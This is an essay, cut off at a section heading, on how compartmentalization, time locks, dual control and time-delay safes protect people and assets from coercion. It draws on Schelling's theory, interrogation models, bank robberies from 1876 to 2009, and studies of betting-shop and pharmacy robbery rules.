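# Compartmentalization and need-to-know rules as protection against coercion, from time-lock safes to AI agents

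## Why knowing a secret makes a person a target

A robber can force a bank cashier who knows the combination of a safe to open it. A member of a resistance network who knows the names of comrades faces the same risk of coercion, as does an owner of cryptocurrency who knows the passphrase that moves it. Compartmentalization divides such knowledge, or the power to act on it, so that no single person has all of it. Banks, armies, underground movements and cryptographers have each developed versions of it. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and often hold passwords to do so, now face a related problem.

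Coercion is the use of threats or force to make someone act or speak. A knowledge holder is a person, organisation or AI agent that a coercer could force to reveal a secret or to do something that depends on one. Need-to-know is the rule that people receive only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A compartment is a body of information that only a named group can access, even if others have the same clearance. A split key is divided into shares, and a set number of holders must combine theirs to use it.

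These arrangements also guard against leaks and spies, but a rule that prevents leaks can make coercion easier, as it did at the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts in 1876. According to the New England Historical Society, the bank hired the Herring Safe Company to fit a new vault lock that needed both a key and a combination. The installer, William Edson, was working with a gang of bank robbers. He copied the key, then advised the bank that only one man, the cashier Whittelsey, should know the combination, and the bank agreed. This reduced the risk of a leak, but it also told the gang whom they would have to force. They spent weeks watching the bank and its employees and planning how to get the combination out of him.

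### Information, acts and proof

A coercer may want information, an act, or proof that the victim has met a demand. A safe combination is information that works for anyone who learns it, so robbers no longer need the cashier once they've been told it, and they can check it by turning the dial. Signing a cheque is an act, so the coercer has to keep the signer present and able to write until the cheque is signed.

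A coercer needs proof that the victim has complied when he cannot see the result himself. A robber rarely needs it, because he can see whether the safe opens. Proof matters more to a party boss who orders people to vote a certain way, or to an interrogator whose prisoner says he has told everything.

A coercer can't get a secret out of someone who doesn't know it. If the coercer wants an act instead, taking away the person's control over it protects him even if he knows how to perform it. Someone who can do what the coercer wants may still be a poor target if nobody can tell afterwards whether he did it.

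### Schelling's argument

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained in general terms why such losses can help. He argued that good communications, complete information and full command of one's own actions and property are not always advantages under threat. A person facing extortion might escape it by drugging his own brain, conspicuously isolating himself, getting his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. These would ordinarily be plain losses, but under extortion they leave the extortionist with nothing to gain from making demands.

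A robber threatens to shoot a cashier because a frightened cashier may hand over the money. Actually shooting the cashier would only leave the robber worse off. If the cashier's fear cannot change what happens to the money, a calculating robber has no reason to make the threat.

Schelling collected everyday cases of protection against coercion. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock system. Police forces issued numbered traffic tickets that nobody could erase, so once an officer had written down the licence number, the driver could no longer threaten him into dropping the ticket. Many universities barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. The same list includes the time lock on a bank vault, which nobody can open before a preset hour, and a former English law that severely punished people for buying off the pirates who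 raided their coast. The law seems cruel to the victims, but it made the pirates less likely to be paid.

Schelling added that a victim's inability to receive or act on a threat protects him only if the coercer can see it before committing himself. Being out of town does not help once a messenger is on the way with a threat that the sender is bound to carry out. A coercer who is unaware of the victim's inability may make the threat, fail, and then do the damage anyway, leaving both worse off.

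His clearest example is the secret ballot. A voter knows how he voted and was free to vote as the local boss demanded, but he cannot prove that he did. The secrecy has to be mandatory, because a voter who could choose to show his ballot could be forced to show it. Without proof, he and the boss both know that any punishment would bear no relation to his actual vote, so the voter is, in Schelling's words, "stripped of his power to be intimidated". For the same reason, he also loses the power to sell his vote.

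The Freedom to Tinker blog post *Erosion of the Secret Ballot* distinguishes weak secrecy, where voters may keep their ballots secret if they wish, from strong secrecy, where they cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Only strong secrecy protects voters from a boss who has power over them. Princeton CITP's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* points out that it works by letting the voter lie to the boss safely. This defence does not work for the cashier, because a robber can see whether the safe opens.

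Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways in which true information can harm people, and two of its categories apply here. A "commitment hazard" arises when learning something weakens a person's ability to commit to a course of action. Blackmail is an example, because it cannot start until the victim learns that the blackmailer has damaging information about him. A "knowing-too-much hazard" arises when possessing information makes someone a target. Bostrom's example is the death of Stalin's wife in 1932, apparently by suicide, which officials attributed to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate were later condemned and executed in a trial that was supposedly about something else. Ignorance would have protected them even though nobody wanted to extract information from them, as some people who threaten a knowledge holder want silence.

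Schelling explicitly assumed a coercer who calculates, and offered rational behaviour as a benchmark for studying real conduct. The assumption proved useful in theory. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) traces much of the later work on information and commitment to Schelling's book, and quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten crediting Schelling with first showing how much the ability or inability to make firm commitments matters. This theoretical success does not show how well the assumption fits an armed robber who has been drinking.

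### A simple model of the decision to attack

The calculating coercer's choice fits in one line. He attacks when

q × y × V > C

Here q is the chance that the holder can comply in time, y is the chance that a holder who can comply will yield, V is the value of the prize, and C is the coercer's expected cost of attacking, including the risk of arrest or injury.

Suppose an attack costs 20,000, the prize is 100,000, and the holder of the secret gives in nine times in ten. If the holder can certainly comply, the expected gain is 1 × 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000, so the attack is profitable. If the holder can comply only one time in ten, the expected gain falls to 9,000, which is less than the attack costs. The attacker breaks even when q, the probability that the holder can comply, is 20,000 / 90,000, or about 0.22.

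The coercer, however, acts on his own estimate of q. If q is really 0.1 but he thinks it is 0.5, he expects 45,000 and attacks.

| True q | q the coercer believes | Gain the coercer expects | Does he attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90,000 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9,000 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 45,000 | Yes |

In the last row, the coercer loses 11,000 on average at the true odds. The holder fares worse, because nine times in ten he cannot meet the demand, yet the coercer thinks there is an even chance that he can.

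The formula also shows why organisations look for arrangements that don't depend on courage. With q at 1, the attack would stop being profitable only if the bank's cashiers refused at gunpoint at least four times in five. Partial inability offers less protection as the prize grows. If the prize rises to 1,000,000, even a q of 0.1 yields an expected 90,000, so the attack is profitable again.

Being unable to comply therefore protects a person only if the inability is real, the coercer believes in it, and it lasts as long as he can wait.

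The first condition, that the inability is real, matters because a bluff is hard to keep up and leaves the money exposed to any robber who tests it, even though it deters a coercer who believes it just as well. Schelling noted that proving something true is easier than proving something false, since someone telling the truth can call in a doctor or open the books. The second condition, belief, is needed to deter the coercer. If nobody outside the bank knows about the inability, it protects the money but doesn't help the cashier until the robbers are already inside.

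Duration is easy to overlook because the formula has no term for time. If a holder cannot comply until eight in the morning, q is near 0 for a robber who must leave by dawn, but 1 for a robber who can hold the cashier's family overnight. Waiting raises C because every extra hour brings a chance of discovery, though for a state with its own prison the increase may be close to zero.

### Why ignorance is hard to prove

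A truck driver can point to the sign on the door, and a coercer can check it by inspecting the lock, but he can't check what someone knows in the same way. A person can prove that he knows a combination by using it, but he has no similar way to prove that he doesn't know it, and a prisoner who knows nothing says much the same things as one who is withholding information.

Cryptographers encountered this problem even in systems designed to avoid it. Julian Assange (1997) described a file system with any number of keys, each opening different data. Under duress, the owner could give up a key that revealed only something embarrassing and harmless, such as love letters. The following year, Assange pointed out that interrogators can never establish that the owner, Alice, has surrendered her last key, and Alice cannot prove it even when she has, so they have a reason to go on beating her. Another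 contributor to the mailing list doubted that people willing to beat Alice would care much whether she had cooperated. A third, Jer (1998), answered in *Re: Deniable Cryptography* that most coercion is milder. Police who raid a house and hold someone overnight are unlikely to keep that person long if a key opens harmless files. Jer conceded that little could be done about captors who can make people disappear.

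The disagreement is over how much time and effort the captor will spend, which *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models directly. An interrogator faces a suspect who may or may not know something. In each period he demands information under threat of torture, and the suspect either reveals something the interrogator can check or is tortured. Torture also burdens the interrogator, through moral repugnance, legal risk or the loss of time he could spend on another prisoner. An informed suspect has some chance of talking in each period, so each silence makes it more likely that this suspect has nothing to reveal. In an example with invented figures, if the interrogator starts at even odds and an informed suspect has a 30 per cent chance of talking in each period, the probability that the suspect is informed falls to about 26 per cent after three silences and about 14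 per cent after five. Eventually the chance of getting information no longer justifies the burden, and the interrogator stops.

A suspect can therefore show that he knows nothing by staying silent, but only slowly, because an informed suspect can stay silent too. The ignorant suspect has to endure the interrogation until his silence is convincing. Talking makes matters worse, because a suspect who gives up one true item shows that he is informed, and the interrogator, who cannot credibly promise to stop, demands more. Baliga and Ely quote an Al Qaeda manual that warns members of this. It is a problem for anyone relying on compartments, since a holder who knows only one piece and surrenders it gives the captor grounds to demand other pieces, which the holder does not have.

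Real interrogators may also change their minds more slowly than the interrogators in the model. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2014 report on CIA detention describes the questioning of Abu Zubaydah, whom the agency suspected of knowing about coming attacks on the United States. The harshest phase, which included waterboarding, began on 4 August 2002. By the sixth day the interrogators thought it unlikely that he had new information about current threats, and on 10 August they told headquarters it was "highly unlikely". Headquarters, which made the decision, still believed he was withholding information and ordered them to continue. The phase ran until 23 August, and personnel at the site concluded afterwards that he had been truthful. He had also told the CIA a good deal about other Al Qaeda matters, which probably made it harder to believe that he knew nothing about coming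 attacks.

This case is not unusual. In *Tortured Logic*, Schiemann (2017) used a game-theoretic model to work through the possible combinations of interrogator and detainee. He found eight outcomes, and detainees are tortured in seven of them. Only two outcomes yield all the information, and an innocent person suffers in both. Leading questions make matters worse, because a detainee who knows nothing can still say yes to a suggested address. Schiemann also notes that more than one in five of the 119 known detainees in the CIA programme were innocent.

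### Protecting the secret and protecting its holder

Keeping people ignorant limits what a captor gets, but it deters him only if he knows they are ignorant. Suppose an organisation in the model divides a secret worth 100,000 so that each holder knows a part worth 10,000. A coercer who understands this expects 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 from any one holder, which is less than his cost of 20,000, so he leaves them alone. A coercer who thinks each holder knows everything attacks as before. The organisation then loses at most 10,000 instead of a possible 100,000, but the captured holder is no better off, and may be worse off for having run out of answers early. Clandestine cells, whose members know few or no people outside their own small group, protect the organisation in this way.

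Protecting the money doesn't necessarily protect the person guarding it. In 1876 the James gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and shot dead the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, who had insisted that a time lock kept him from opening the safe. According to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history published by the OCC, the US bank regulator, the robbers left with $26.70 and $15,000 remained in the vault.

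An organisation can also limit the damage after a capture by changing whatever the captive knew. Abu Zubaydah told a CIA psychologist that he had expected every captured member to talk eventually, and that members should be able to count on the organisation to adjust its plans and protect its people once someone with knowledge was in custody. If the organisation replaces a secret within a day, the captive has to keep silent for only a day. But the captor may not know that the information is out of date, and may press just as hard for it.

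A bank can also protect the cashier instead of the money by telling staff to hand over the cash on demand. In the model, this raises y from 0.9 to 1 and the robber's expected gain from 90,000 to 100,000. That makes future robberies slightly more attractive, but it removes most of the robber's reason to hurt anyone during a robbery.

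## Time locks on bank vaults

A bank can tell its staff to hand over the cash in a till, but American banks of the 1860s and 1870s could seldom afford to lose the contents of a vault. Depositors had no insurance, and a single robbery could ruin a bank. The OCC gives the example of a bank in Liberty, Missouri, that failed after robbers took $58,000 in 1866. Bankers needed a vault that the cashier could not open during the hours when a gang could get him alone.

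### From the lock to the cashier

Before the 1850s, skilled burglars could often open a safe without anyone's help, by manipulating the lock, drilling or blasting. Harder steel and better combination locks, which spread in the 1860s, made this much slower. According to *Short-lived time lock companies*, a history of the lock trade, robbers then turned to the people who knew the combination. In what was then called a "masked robbery", a gang broke into the home of the bank's cashier or president at night and forced him to reveal the combination. Few places had telephones or central alarms, so in a country town the gang might have until morning to empty the safe. Robbers left some victims tied up, but killed others or shut them in the vault, where they could suffocate before anyone came.

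Burglars kept trying to defeat the locks. CrimeReads describes a device from about 1868 called the "little joker", a wire fixed to a disc of paper or tinfoil, which a burglar hid under the dial knob. When the staff opened the safe the next day, the wire pricked the disc wherever the dial stopped, and the burglar came back to read the marks. The Lillie Safe Company changed its locks to prevent this, and by the early 1870s burglars preferred diamond-tipped drills. Many professional burglars avoided violence because it drew attention and brought longer sentences. Coercing the cashier was one of several methods, and it probably became more attractive each time a lock maker blocked another.

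The Northampton robbery was a masked robbery of this kind. Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note* describes how the gang entered Whittelsey's house shortly after midnight on 26 January 1876, handcuffed the seven people in it and questioned him separately. He refused to give the combination, then gave a false one. The robbers told him to repeat it, and when he couldn't, they knew he was lying. He finally gave the real numbers, believing them useless without the key, which Edson had already copied for the gang.

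The burglary of the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York, on Sunday 27 October 1878, is documented in more detail. Just after six in the morning, masked men entered the apartment above the bank where the janitor, Louis Werckle, lived with his wife and mother-in-law. CrimeReads reports that they made him give the combination of the outer vault door, 30-9-25, at gunpoint, and threatened to come back and kill him if it was wrong. The combination worked, and they spent about three hours breaking open the steel safe inside with wedges, chisels and sledgehammers. The *New-York Tribune*, whose reports appear in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*, put the loss at $2,747,700 in bonds and $11,000 in cash.

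The janitor, Werckle, had no obvious need for the combination. *A Great American Bank Robbery* (1879), a newspaper account, repeats a claim that janitors of New York bank buildings usually held vault combinations. The *Tribune* blamed the managers, since any poor man in Werckle's place "might be tempted or forced to give up such a secret". It also suspected him of helping the robbers. The police arrested him and released him the same day.

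Most of the bonds were registered in the bank's name, so the thieves could not easily sell them. Instead, a lawyer offered to return them for a large payment and threatened to start a run on the bank if it refused. In December Congress authorised duplicates of the stolen federal bonds, which removed most of the reason to pay. The bank reopened in March 1879, after depositors had gone more than four months without access to their money.

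### Two people, two combinations

James Sargent, a lock maker in Rochester, New York, had already patented a defence against this kind of robbery in 1868. The Hagley Museum, which holds a model of the invention, quotes his explanation. His design put two locks on one door and let the owner choose how they worked together. In one setting, either lock released the bolts, so a fault in one did not shut the bank out of its vault. In the other, both locks had to release, so two people with different combinations had to open the door together. Sargent thought this valuable for banks because burglars "sometimes force the single holder of the combination to proceed to the bank". Requiring both people also stopped either from stealing alone. Bankers call this dual control, and cryptographers later extended the idea to keys split into any number of shares.

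A bank had to weigh the risk of being locked out against the risk of an unauthorized opening. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two locks jams independently once in 1,000 openings. If either lock can open the door, the bank is locked out only when both jam, which happens once in a million openings. If the door needs both locks, one jam is enough to lock the bank out, which happens about twice in 1,000 openings. Dual control also doesn't stop a gang that is willing to coerce both keyholders at their homes in one night.

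### How Sargent's time lock worked

Sargent later turned to time locks, which were already decades old by the 1870s. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* dates the first examples to 1831 or earlier, and reports that one by Amos Holbrook foiled a burglary in Massachusetts in 1858. Bankers were reluctant to install locks that kept them out as well as thieves, but that changed after a series of robberies in the late 1860s in which gangs kidnapped bank managers.

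Sargent's own time lock was first used at the First National Bank of Morrison, Illinois, in 1874, according to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*. Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock*, a dealer's page that repeats the maker's account, dates this to 26 May. It adds that Sargent used parts from two kitchen clocks and that the lock was in use for nearly forty years.

Sargent (1875), in *Improvement in time-locks*, his US patent 165,878, gave the reason for a second kind of lock in one line: with a combination or key lock alone, "burglars can force the holders of the combination or key to unlock the door". He saw two faults in earlier time locks. Some worked alone, so once the hour came, anybody could open the door. Others joined the clock and the lock in a single unit, and a burglar who smashed the lock put the clock out of action too. His design avoided both faults, and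 worked as follows:

1. A bar connects the bolts of the vault door and carries two studs. A combination lock blocks one stud and a time lock blocks the other. Nobody can draw the bolts back until both locks have released, and because the locks are separate, the time lock can sit anywhere on the door.
2. Before closing the vault, a member of staff turns two dials back from 0 to the number of hours it should stay shut. The scale runs to 48, and Sargent's example is Saturday night to Monday morning. Turning the dials back also winds the clocks, so nobody can set the lock and forget to wind it.
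3. The time lock has its own bolt, which a catch holds in the locked position. This bolt is in two parts with a spring between them, so staff can set it while the door is still open. When they shut the door and throw the main bolts, the spring turns the second part into place.
4. Each dial has its own clock movement and its own pin. The dials run forward as the hours pass, and when one reaches 0 its pin pushes the catch aside. The bolt of the time lock then turns out of the way.
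5. The vault now opens to anyone with the combination. A further pin stops the clock, which leaves the dial at 0 for the next setting.

The door opens only when both the combination lock and the time lock have released, which protects against a cashier being forced to open it early. The time lock needs only one of its two clocks to release, so one stopped clock does not cause a lockout. The only drawback is that the time lock releases early if either clock runs fast, but the combination lock still keeps the door shut.

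A time lock prevents even a cashier who knows the combination from opening the vault at two in the morning. If the Manhattan Savings Institution had set such a lock on Saturday evening, Werckle's combination would have been useless until Monday. *A brief history of the time lock industry* points out that sharing the combination with more employees also became less risky, because none of them could come back at night and use it. Banks advertised their time locks prominently to deter robbers.

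### The fear of a lockout

If a time lock jams, the bank cannot reach its money, even if its officials know the combination. A second clock reduces this risk only if the two clocks fail for separate reasons, and years of neglect may stop both.

Time lock makers required a yearly inspection. *A brief history of the time lock industry* puts its cost at about $10, plus $5 for insurance against the expense of a lockout. The lock itself cost about $400 in 1874 and could cost as much as the safe it went into. The same history reports no documented lockout with a properly maintained mechanical lock that had at least two movements. That is reassuring, but a lockout would itself suggest poor maintenance, so the condition "properly maintained" may exclude some failures. Electronic time locks of the 1970s were less reliable, partly because of battery failures.

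Bankers' willingness to pay such prices is some evidence that they thought the locks worked, but only indirect evidence that the locks did work. The trade histories contain no counts of masked robberies before and after banks adopted the locks, like those researchers later collected for time-delay safes in shops.

### Robbers who waited

A time lock has to release every working day, at an hour anyone can learn by watching the bank. It gives no protection during business hours. The James gang came to Northfield in the afternoon, and Heywood told them the time lock prevented him from opening the safe. The OCC notes that the safe was unlocked at the time, but the robbers believed him and never tried the door.

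Other robbers arrived early. *New York Bank Robbery*, a news report from March 1950, describes five gunmen who held 17 employees of a bank in Long Island City until the vault's time lock released, then left with $64,000. A few years later, Time reported that three men had seized a young bank clerk outside his home in Queens and driven him to his branch. They waited on the pavement for the manager and went in at 8.52, once all the staff had arrived. Dual control would not have stopped them, because the two people needed to open a vault must both be at the bank every morning.

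| Rule for opening the vault | Gang holds one keyholder at 2 a.m. | Gang holds both at 2 a.m. | Gang controls both at opening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either keyholder | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Both keyholders | Stays shut | Opens | Opens |
| Either keyholder, plus time lock | Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens |
| Both keyholders, plus time lock | Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens |

Robbers are much safer waiting in a private house than inside a bank, where a customer or a passing policeman may notice them. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* describes a "tiger kidnapping" as a crime in which criminals take a hostage, usually at gunpoint, and force a relative to help with a theft. According to Breen's *Huge increase in robberies*, there were about 45 in Northern Ireland in 2004, up from 37 the year before. Gangs targeted other businesses as well as banks. In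 October 2004 a gang took a man and two children to a derelict house while the children's mother emptied the safe at the post office where she worked.

A hostage also changes what the robbers can demand. Robbers who force a man to open a vault normally have to stand beside him. If they hold his family somewhere else, they can make him go to work alone, get past the guards with his own pass and bring the money out.

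### The Northern Bank robbery

The vault at the Northern Bank's cash centre, in its central Belfast headquarters, was under dual control, with one managerial and one supervisory keyholder on each shift. For the late shift on Monday 20 December 2004, the keyholders were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and Chris Ward, a junior colleague. It was the week before Christmas, and the vault was unusually full.

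The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports a prosecutor's account in court of what happened. At about ten on Sunday night, a gang took over Ward's home in west Belfast, where he lived with his parents and brother. Other men, dressed as police officers, got into McMullan's isolated house in County Down by telling him that a relative had been in an accident. They put a gun to his head, tied up him and his wife, and drove her away. They brought Ward there and told the two men what to do the next day.

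In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*, McMullan recalled that the robbers repeatedly threatened to damage his wife "beyond repair" if anything went wrong.

The robbers left at six in the morning, and the two officials went to work at midday with mobile phones the gang had given them. At 6.19 that evening Ward walked out of the building with more than £1 million in a holdall, handed it to a man at a bus stop and was back by 6.28. This was apparently a trial run, and it showed the gang that Ward was obeying and that nobody was stopping him. Later, a van of the type that security firms use drew up at the cash centre, and the guards let it in. McMullan and Ward loaded it, and the van returned 15 minutes later for a second load.

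The men holding Ward's family left at 10.15, ordering that nobody call the police before eleven. The gang released McMullan's wife in a forest, and she reached a nearby house and raised the alarm. Police first estimated the loss at a little over £22 million, as Pogatchnik reported for the Associated Press that week, but the settled figure is £26.5 million.

Ward said that no robber ever entered the bank. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, he also said he did not use the bank's confidential helpline for such cases because "your family were gone" if you rang it. The bank had trained staff on how to deal with kidnapping only weeks earlier, and the robbers knew. They mentioned a lecture that McMullan had attended the previous week and told him to forget what he had heard there. If an alarm depends on an employee whose family is held hostage, the gang can order him not to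 use it.

### Why two keyholders were not enough

Requiring two people to open a vault makes an attack more expensive, but only by a roughly fixed amount. In the earlier example, seizing one keyholder costs 20,000 and there is a nine-in-ten chance that he gives in, so the attack is profitable if the prize is above 20,000 / 0.9, or about 22,000. With two keyholders, the cost doubles to 40,000 and the chance that both give in falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the prize has to exceed about 49,000. On these figures, dual control deters attacks on prizes between 22,000 and 49,000, but a vault holding tens of millions is far above that range. The calculation also overstates the deterrent by treating the two decisions as independent. The Belfast gang held both men together and threatened both families, which probably made it almost certain that both would comply.

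Dual control works better if a gang cannot find out who the two keyholders are. At the Northern Bank, this was easy to learn. According to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*, Ward's barrister told the court that the keyholder rota hung inside a door in the cash centre, where the 35 or 40 people who worked there could see it, as could cleaners, security staff and a delivery firm's employees. McMullan testified, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*, that he had not known Ward was the second keyholder for that shift until the gang brought Ward to the house, so by his account the gang knew this before he did.

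The police came to suspect Ward. He had drawn up the rota on the Friday before the robbery, and the prosecution argued that he had deliberately put himself on the shift, which he denied throughout. In 2008 the prosecution abandoned the case during the trial after accepting that the rota change came from a chance decision by management, and the judge acquitted him.

Werckle had faced the same suspicion in 1878. An employee who opens a vault under threat does what an accomplice would do, and some accomplices claim they were threatened. Breen describes a Securicor employee, Keith Winward, who said that masked men had seized his home and family before a £1 million theft in 1996. A court heard that he had left the front door open for them, and he went to prison for 15 years. Someone who can open a vault therefore risks being coerced and then accused of complicity, and a lock that he could not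 have opened would protect him from both.

### What banks changed afterwards

The Northern Bank's most effective response may have been to make its stolen notes worthless by replacing its entire series of £10, £20, £50 and £100 notes. The Irish Examiner's *Bank to change notes to beat raiders* said this would involve withdrawing up to £300 million in notes at a cost of £5 million. Like the duplicate bonds of 1878, the replacement required nothing from the people the robbers had threatened. However, the new notes would take eight weeks to reach circulation, and the change did not affect the roughly £4.5 million that the gang had taken in other banks' notes and foreign currency.

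The bank also admitted that its security had failed. The Irish Times' *Pensioner on duty during Northern Bank raid* reported a review of its cameras and swipe cards, and possibly of the cash centre's location. By the time Breen wrote, the bank described the chance of a similar robbery as "minimised", but had published nothing that would let an outsider check this. Its staff were less confident, and up to 40 people at the headquarters asked for transfers to other branches, BreakingNews.ie reported.

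The method continued to work elsewhere. In February 2006 robbers kidnapped the family of an employee at a Securitas cash depot in Kent. Fealty (2006) suggested in *‘Tiger’ Bank raid nets up to £40 million* that gangs had found a weakness in the whole system of storing and moving cash. In 2009 a gang in Dublin held three people hostage, including the girlfriend of a junior Bank of Ireland employee, and forced him to carry out €7.6 million. The 24-year-old employee was able to remove the money using only his own access.

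Irish police and banks had by then agreed on how to respond when robbers took captives. In a 2010 debate in the Oireachtas, the Irish legislature, a government speaker said that the protocols typically provide for crisis management teams and put the safe return of the captives ahead of arresting the robbers. The police do not publish the details, probably because robbers could learn from them, as the Belfast gang knew about McMullan's lecture.

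## Time-delay safes in betting shops and pharmacies

A time lock works for a vault that stays shut all night, but a shop needs its cash and stock during the day, when it may also be robbed. Many shops therefore use a time-delay safe, which staff can open at any hour, but only after a wait. The Ontario College of Pharmacists requires these safes in the pharmacies it regulates. According to its *Time-Delayed Safes*, an electronic timer must keep the safe shut for a preset period of at least five minutes after someone enters the correct combination.

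### What happens during a robbery

When a robber orders a pharmacist to open the safe, the pharmacist can enter the code, but this only starts a timer, and neither of them can shorten the wait. The robber can stay and risk a customer walking in or the police arriving, or he can leave with whatever is outside the safe. *Robbery Characteristics and Employee Injuries in Convenience Stores* (Faulkner, Landsittel and Hendricks, 2001) cites industry training material saying that most robberies last no more than 90 seconds. A five-minute delay is more than three times that long. A robber who is willing to wait still gets the drugs, so the delay works mainly by making the robbery take longer and increasing the risk of being caught.

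If a manager had an override code that opened the safe at once, a robber would have a reason to keep threatening people until somebody used it, and an employee who didn't know the code couldn't prove it. Ontario bans override codes, keys and every other way around the delay.

The delay deters a robber only if he knows about it beforehand, so Ontario pharmacies must post a sign about the safe at every public entrance. According to INsauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*, police credit these signs with deterring robbers. A Mississauga pharmacist who had used such a safe for just over a year agreed that it should deter robbers, though not all.

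The signs also have to be true. In *Robbery Deterrence*, Crow and Bull (1975) studied convenience stores with drop safes, which let a clerk put money in but not take it out. The safes carried the words "Clerk cannot open this safe". Crow and Bull warned other shops not to use such a sign as a bluff. Employee turnover in the stores they studied was 80 per cent, and clerks chat with customers, so people would find out. A robber who has heard that the signs are false may try to beat a clerk in another store into opening a safe that he really can't open.

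### Betting shops in Victoria

In the 1980s, the Totalizator Agency Board (TAB), a state agency, ran about 430 betting outlets in Victoria, Australia. It introduced three measures in all but the lowest-risk country offices and advertised them with notices at the entrances. In late 1980 it gave selling staff a cash box with a time lock. In late 1981 it limited the cash at each selling position to A$500, and it later adjusted this limit for busier and quieter shops. In late 1987 it fitted the main safes with adjustable time locks.

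*Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) compares police counts of robberies at TAB betting shops with those for banks and for commercial premises generally. The TAB would not publish the amounts stolen, so the paper gives them as an index, with the 1979 average set at 100.

| Year | TAB robberies | Bank robberies | All commercial premises (firearm robberies only) | Average TAB loss per robbery (1979 = 100) |
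|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 |

TAB robberies fell from 40 in 1979 to 14 in 1988, while bank robberies rose from 35 to 61. The comparison with commercial premises in general depends on the year. By 1986, robberies of commercial premises had risen by about a third and TAB robberies had fallen by three-quarters, but in 1988 commercial robberies also dropped below their 1979 level. The best evidence for the safes is probably the fall in TAB robberies from 47 in 1980 to 20 in 1981, right after the cash boxes arrived and before the cash limit had time to make a difference.

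In 1987, however, TAB robberies nearly tripled to 28, while robberies of commercial premises in general rose by only 9 per cent. The average TAB loss also rose above its 1979 level. Multiplying the number of robberies by the average loss shows that robbers took about as much from the betting shops in 1987 as in the previous six years combined. Clarke and McGrath do not explain the rebound. The main safes had no time locks until late that year, so robbers may have learned to ignore the cash drawers and demand the money in the safe, which would fit the larger losses.

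After the main safes got time locks, TAB robberies halved, but so did bank robberies, and the average TAB loss stayed high. In the first half of 1989, the TAB had only one robbery, which netted A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggest that news of the new safes took time to reach criminals.

They also estimated whether the cash boxes had saved more than they cost. They assumed that without the boxes TAB robberies would have followed the trend for other premises, and that each would have cost as much as in 1979 and 1980. On those assumptions, the TAB would have lost A$771,209 from 1981 to 1986. It lost A$157,064, and the boxes cost A$360,000, which leaves a saving of about A$254,000. This estimate attributes any savings from the cash limit to the boxes, and it leaves out the following year, 1987, which was expensive.

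### British Columbia's pharmacy rule

Pharmacy robbers usually want opioids, which they can sell. In September 2015 the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, the provincial regulator, began requiring pharmacies to keep narcotics in a locked metal safe with a time delay of at least five minutes. The same rules required security cameras, motion sensors in the dispensary, and signs about the cameras, the safe and the limited stock of drugs. Pharmacies that the public could enter when no pharmacist was present also needed a monitored alarm and physical barriers.

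Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, tested whether monthly police counts of robberies changed when the rules took effect. Their data started in 2001 for Vancouver and in 2006 for three other regions, and ended in April 2017. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. One term switched from 0 to 1 when the rules began, to capture a sudden drop. Another counted the months since then, to capture a change in the trend. Other terms allowed for the long-run trend, the season and the length of the month. They started with all the terms in the model, then removed the statistically insignificant ones one at a time.

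| Region | Full model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Immediate drop of 83% | Immediate drop of 94% |
| Rest of the Lower Mainland | No significant effect | Fall of about 20% a month |
| Interior | Fall of about 20% a month (weak evidence) | Fall of about 19% a month (weak evidence) |
| Vancouver Island | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Regulators elsewhere have quoted the 94 per cent figure as the result for the whole province, although it applies only to Vancouver. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 98 per cent for the final model and 30 to 96 per cent for the full one. There is good evidence of a large drop in Vancouver, but its exact size is uncertain.

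Pharmacy robberies are rare, so a few incidents can change the results. Andresen and colleagues think the low counts on Vancouver Island probably hid any effect there. A monthly fall of 20 per cent, though smaller than Vancouver's, would compound to more than 90 per cent over a year. In a region with few robberies, that could mean a drop from a handful of incidents to one or none.

In Vancouver the decline seems to have begun in 2014, a year before the rules took effect. Andresen and colleagues attribute this to two months in 2013 with unusually many robberies, which made 2014 look like the start of a decline. The College also told them that most pharmacies had complied by the starting date, so some must have installed their safes earlier, and those safes could have caused part of the early decline. No installation dates were available to check this.

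Some other explanations for the sudden drop in pharmacy robberies look weaker. The general trend does not account for it, because robbery as a whole had been falling in Vancouver for years while pharmacy robberies rose. Local police leaders said they had not changed their methods in a way that would explain it. Illicit fentanyl was reaching the province at about that time and may have reduced demand for stolen pharmacy drugs, but the overdose crisis worsened sharply only about a year after the rules began.

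The College paid for the study, and one of the five authors worked there, though Andresen and colleagues state that the College played no role in the design or analysis.

### Alberta, Ontario and CVS

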